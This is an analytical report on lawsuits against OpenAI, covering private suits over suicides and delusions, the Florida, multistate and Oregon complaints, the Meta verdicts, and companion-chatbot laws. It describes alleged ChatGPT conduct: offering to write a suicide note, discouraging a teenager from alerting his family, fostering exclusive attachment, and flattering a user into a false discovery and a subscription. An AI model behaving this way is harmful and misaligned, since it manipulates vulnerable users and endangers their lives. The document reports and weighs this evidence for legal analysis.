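The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT helped him prepare and offered to write a suicide note. They say that when he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find, it discouraged him and asked to be "the first place where someone actually sees you". If the transcript is accurate, that reply encouraged the exclusive attachment that OpenAI defines as emotional reliance.

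Raine died on 11 April, almost two weeks before OpenAI began to release HH, so that version played no part in his death. OpenAI's admission that the update was too flattering is only indirect evidence about the versions he used.

In November 2025 plaintiffs filed seven more suits in California. The plaintiffs included Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whom ChatGPT had convinced of a false mathematical discovery, and the families of Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking, who had also died by suicide. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* lists negligence, wrongful death, assisted suicide and product liability among the claims, and reports the argument that OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safety measures. The plaintiffs asked that ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm and alert an emergency contact. These remedies would take effect once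 someone was already in crisis, and would not stop OpenAI from training ChatGPT on users' approval. Ending the conversation could also leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

Brooks's suit has unusually detailed evidence of flattery. According to Florida's complaint, Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, examined Brooks's conversation logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent. Giving the same messages to another version of the model would show how much of this came from OpenAI's choices and how much any chatbot would do with such a user.

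California's courts have combined many of the private suits in a single proceeding, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. This lets one judge manage the shared preliminary work, including disputes over documents, but each plaintiff still has to prove what happened in their own case. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law expects four more suits that it filed with other lawyers on 14 October 2026 to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT's design was defective.

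In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death. It argued that he had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had pointed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use. The first argument bears on causation, which remains the main difficulty for private plaintiffs. The referrals are a weaker defense, because a chatbot could recommend a crisis line and still give dangerous advice in the next message.

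### Florida's complaint and its sources

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Sam Altman as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's Office accused the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The complaint contains little new evidence of this. Florida pleads OpenAI's public statements from its own knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", which means it has reason to think those claims are true but has not yet proved them.

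The footnotes cite press reports, academic studies, other people's lawsuits and material from the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI. That trial produced internal material, including the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but the entries Florida quotes are about money and the company's structure, not the tuning of ChatGPT.

Florida alleges that in spring 2024 OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and cut its safety testing to a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. For the claim about Altman, the complaint cites only a 2024 Futurism article about whistleblowers. It doesn't mention the Model Behavior team's objection to HH, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries had reported six months before Florida sued. That objection would have supported this part of the case better, because the testers complained specifically about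 flattery and prolonged conversations.

Florida alleges that ChatGPT agrees with users, imitates human feeling and suggests further topics because longer conversations give OpenAI training data and sell subscriptions. It again cites Brooks, who bought a subscription after ChatGPT told him he needed one to develop his theory. His purchase is a more convincing example of a financial motive than heavy use alone, because extra messages from an existing subscriber cost OpenAI money.

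Other evidence in the complaint is weaker. Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". A court can't tell how much of this was sycophancy without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer. The state also relies on Fang and colleagues' finding that heavier users were lonelier, but the trial did not assign anyone to heavy use, so this finding doesn't establish that heavy use caused the loneliness.

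Florida describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate people. The public evidence does not establish this, but the state may not have to prove intent, because its unfairness claim depends on the injury a practice causes. A company could therefore be liable even if nobody there wanted its chatbot to flatter users.

The case spent its first months in a dispute over which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July, arguing that one count rested on the federal children's online privacy law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In September, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge had returned it to state court. The ruling did not decide whether Florida's allegations are true.

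### The suits of October and November 2026

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company called ChatGPT safe while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm and violence. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. The states point to whistleblowers and other insiders to show that the company knew of the dangers.

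The eight states have the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits don't amount to eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion. Each suit is still a separate chance to persuade a court.

Arizona has made the most specific allegations about compulsive use. It accuses OpenAI of concealing features that made ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and led users, including minors, to spend more time on it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026), Attorney General Kris Mayes blamed "a trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelms the chatbot's safeguards. Because this allegation concerns training, Arizona could reasonably demand OpenAI's reward signals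 and their weights as evidence.

Most of the eight states' claims rest on general consumer-protection law. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. That law concerns how companies design services for minors as well as what they say about those services. The states want civil penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT, and the profits they say OpenAI made from young users it harmed, Geo News (2026) reported.

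Oregon followed on 17 November, suing OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion. It accuses the company of deliberately giving ChatGPT features "designed to hook users", according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The state quotes Altman's remark that people rely on ChatGPT too much, and that some young people can't make a decision without telling it everything. The remark is good evidence that he knew about reliance, but weaker evidence of concealment, because he made it in public.

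Oregon also challenges ChatGPT for Teens, the version that OpenAI introduced in August. It cites tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which this version offered no source of help in a quarter of the more than 200 cases that called for a crisis response. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) points out that the earlier suits, by contrast, may depend entirely on incidents from before this version existed.

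### OpenAI's defence

In response to the Florida suit, OpenAI cited its age-prediction software, parental controls and stricter default settings for users whose age is uncertain. Florida alleges that the free version has no age verification. Both could be accurate, since predicting someone's age from their behaviour is different from verifying it. After the October suits, the company said it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

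OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media questioned whether the company knows which users are teenagers. The average could also be this low even if a minority used ChatGPT heavily. If 95 per cent of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on it and the other 5 per cent spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes.

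OpenAI is likely to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech, and that the people harmed were in crisis before they used it, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The speech argument failed at an early stage in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a boy who had used Character.AI. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she let claims about the app's design proceed. The parties later agreed to settle, so there was no verdict on the question.

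The argument about prior crisis is stronger against the families than against the states, because a family has to show that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death. A state suing for deception can focus on what OpenAI told millions of people about safety, and it may win penalties without proving what caused any death.

### What the Meta cases decided

Those penalties can be large. In 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. It counted 75,000 violations, and the penalty was $375 million, the legal maximum of $5,000 for each. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the public nuisance, for a total of $942 million. At Florida's maximum of $10,000 each, the same number of violations would cost $750 million.

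The verdict concerned Meta's social platforms. The lawsuit exposed the argument inside Meta over romantic chatbots, but the jury's penalty does not establish that those chatbots were unlawful. It is unclear whether the judge's August order applies to them.

In August 2026, Meta also settled claims by nearly every state, ending a trial over whether it had designed its platforms to addict teenagers. It could pay up to $18 billion, and it agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, including better age detection. Meta's chatbots run inside those apps, so better age detection could affect who can use them, but Meta would still decide what it rewards in training.

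These cases were about deception or social-media design, but both give OpenAI's opponents a reason to look for differences between the company's public promises and its internal records. For example, OpenAI has said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If its records contradicted this, a state could challenge the statement even without a law on reward signals. However, companies can reduce this risk by saying less. Florida has already quoted OpenAI's April 2025 post about sycophancy against it, which may discourage other companies from being as open about their mistakes.

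The 42 attorneys general investigating OpenAI may obtain the internal records that Florida lacked, including records on the decision to launch HH. New York's subpoena covers user retention, advertising and the policies that govern the company's models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators have mostly dealt with warnings, emergencies and users' ages. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. An earlier version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop these chatbots from encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025.

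In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, began an inquiry into the effects of companion chatbots on children. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. The table compares these measures with a court order that Florida requested in September 2026.

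| Measure | What it requires | Whether it reaches training |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | A notice that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled, and a published protocol on suicide and self-harm. For known minors, break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content | Only as far as a company needs to retrain a model to prevent harmful content |
| New York's companion law | A protocol for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm, and regular notices that the user is not talking to a human | Not directly |
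| FTC inquiry | Information about engagement, revenue, testing and safeguards | It can reveal training practices but does not change them |
| Florida's requested order | An end to ChatGPT soliciting engagement by prolonging conversations, among other restrictions | Yes, if a court grants it |

A reminder every three hours would miss anyone who depends on a chatbot but keeps each session short. The rules on suicide could prevent serious harm, but a company could obey them and still give user approval a large weight in training. SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue, so courts may have to decide how well a company's safeguards must work.

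Florida's request goes much further. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state also wants to bar minors from ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models, which did not address the complaint about prolonged conversations. Florida filed the motion on 28 September, and the judge appears not to have ruled on it by late November.

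If the judge grants the request, it will be hard to define what counts as soliciting engagement. A companion chatbot that begs a user not to leave clearly does. But a chatbot also prolongs a conversation when it asks for a missing detail before answering a medical question, or asks a lonely person what makes it hard to talk to friends. A ban on follow-up questions would be easy to enforce but would make the chatbot worse at both tasks. A ban on rewarding conversation length in training would be more precise, but the court would need access to OpenAI's reward signals to enforce it.
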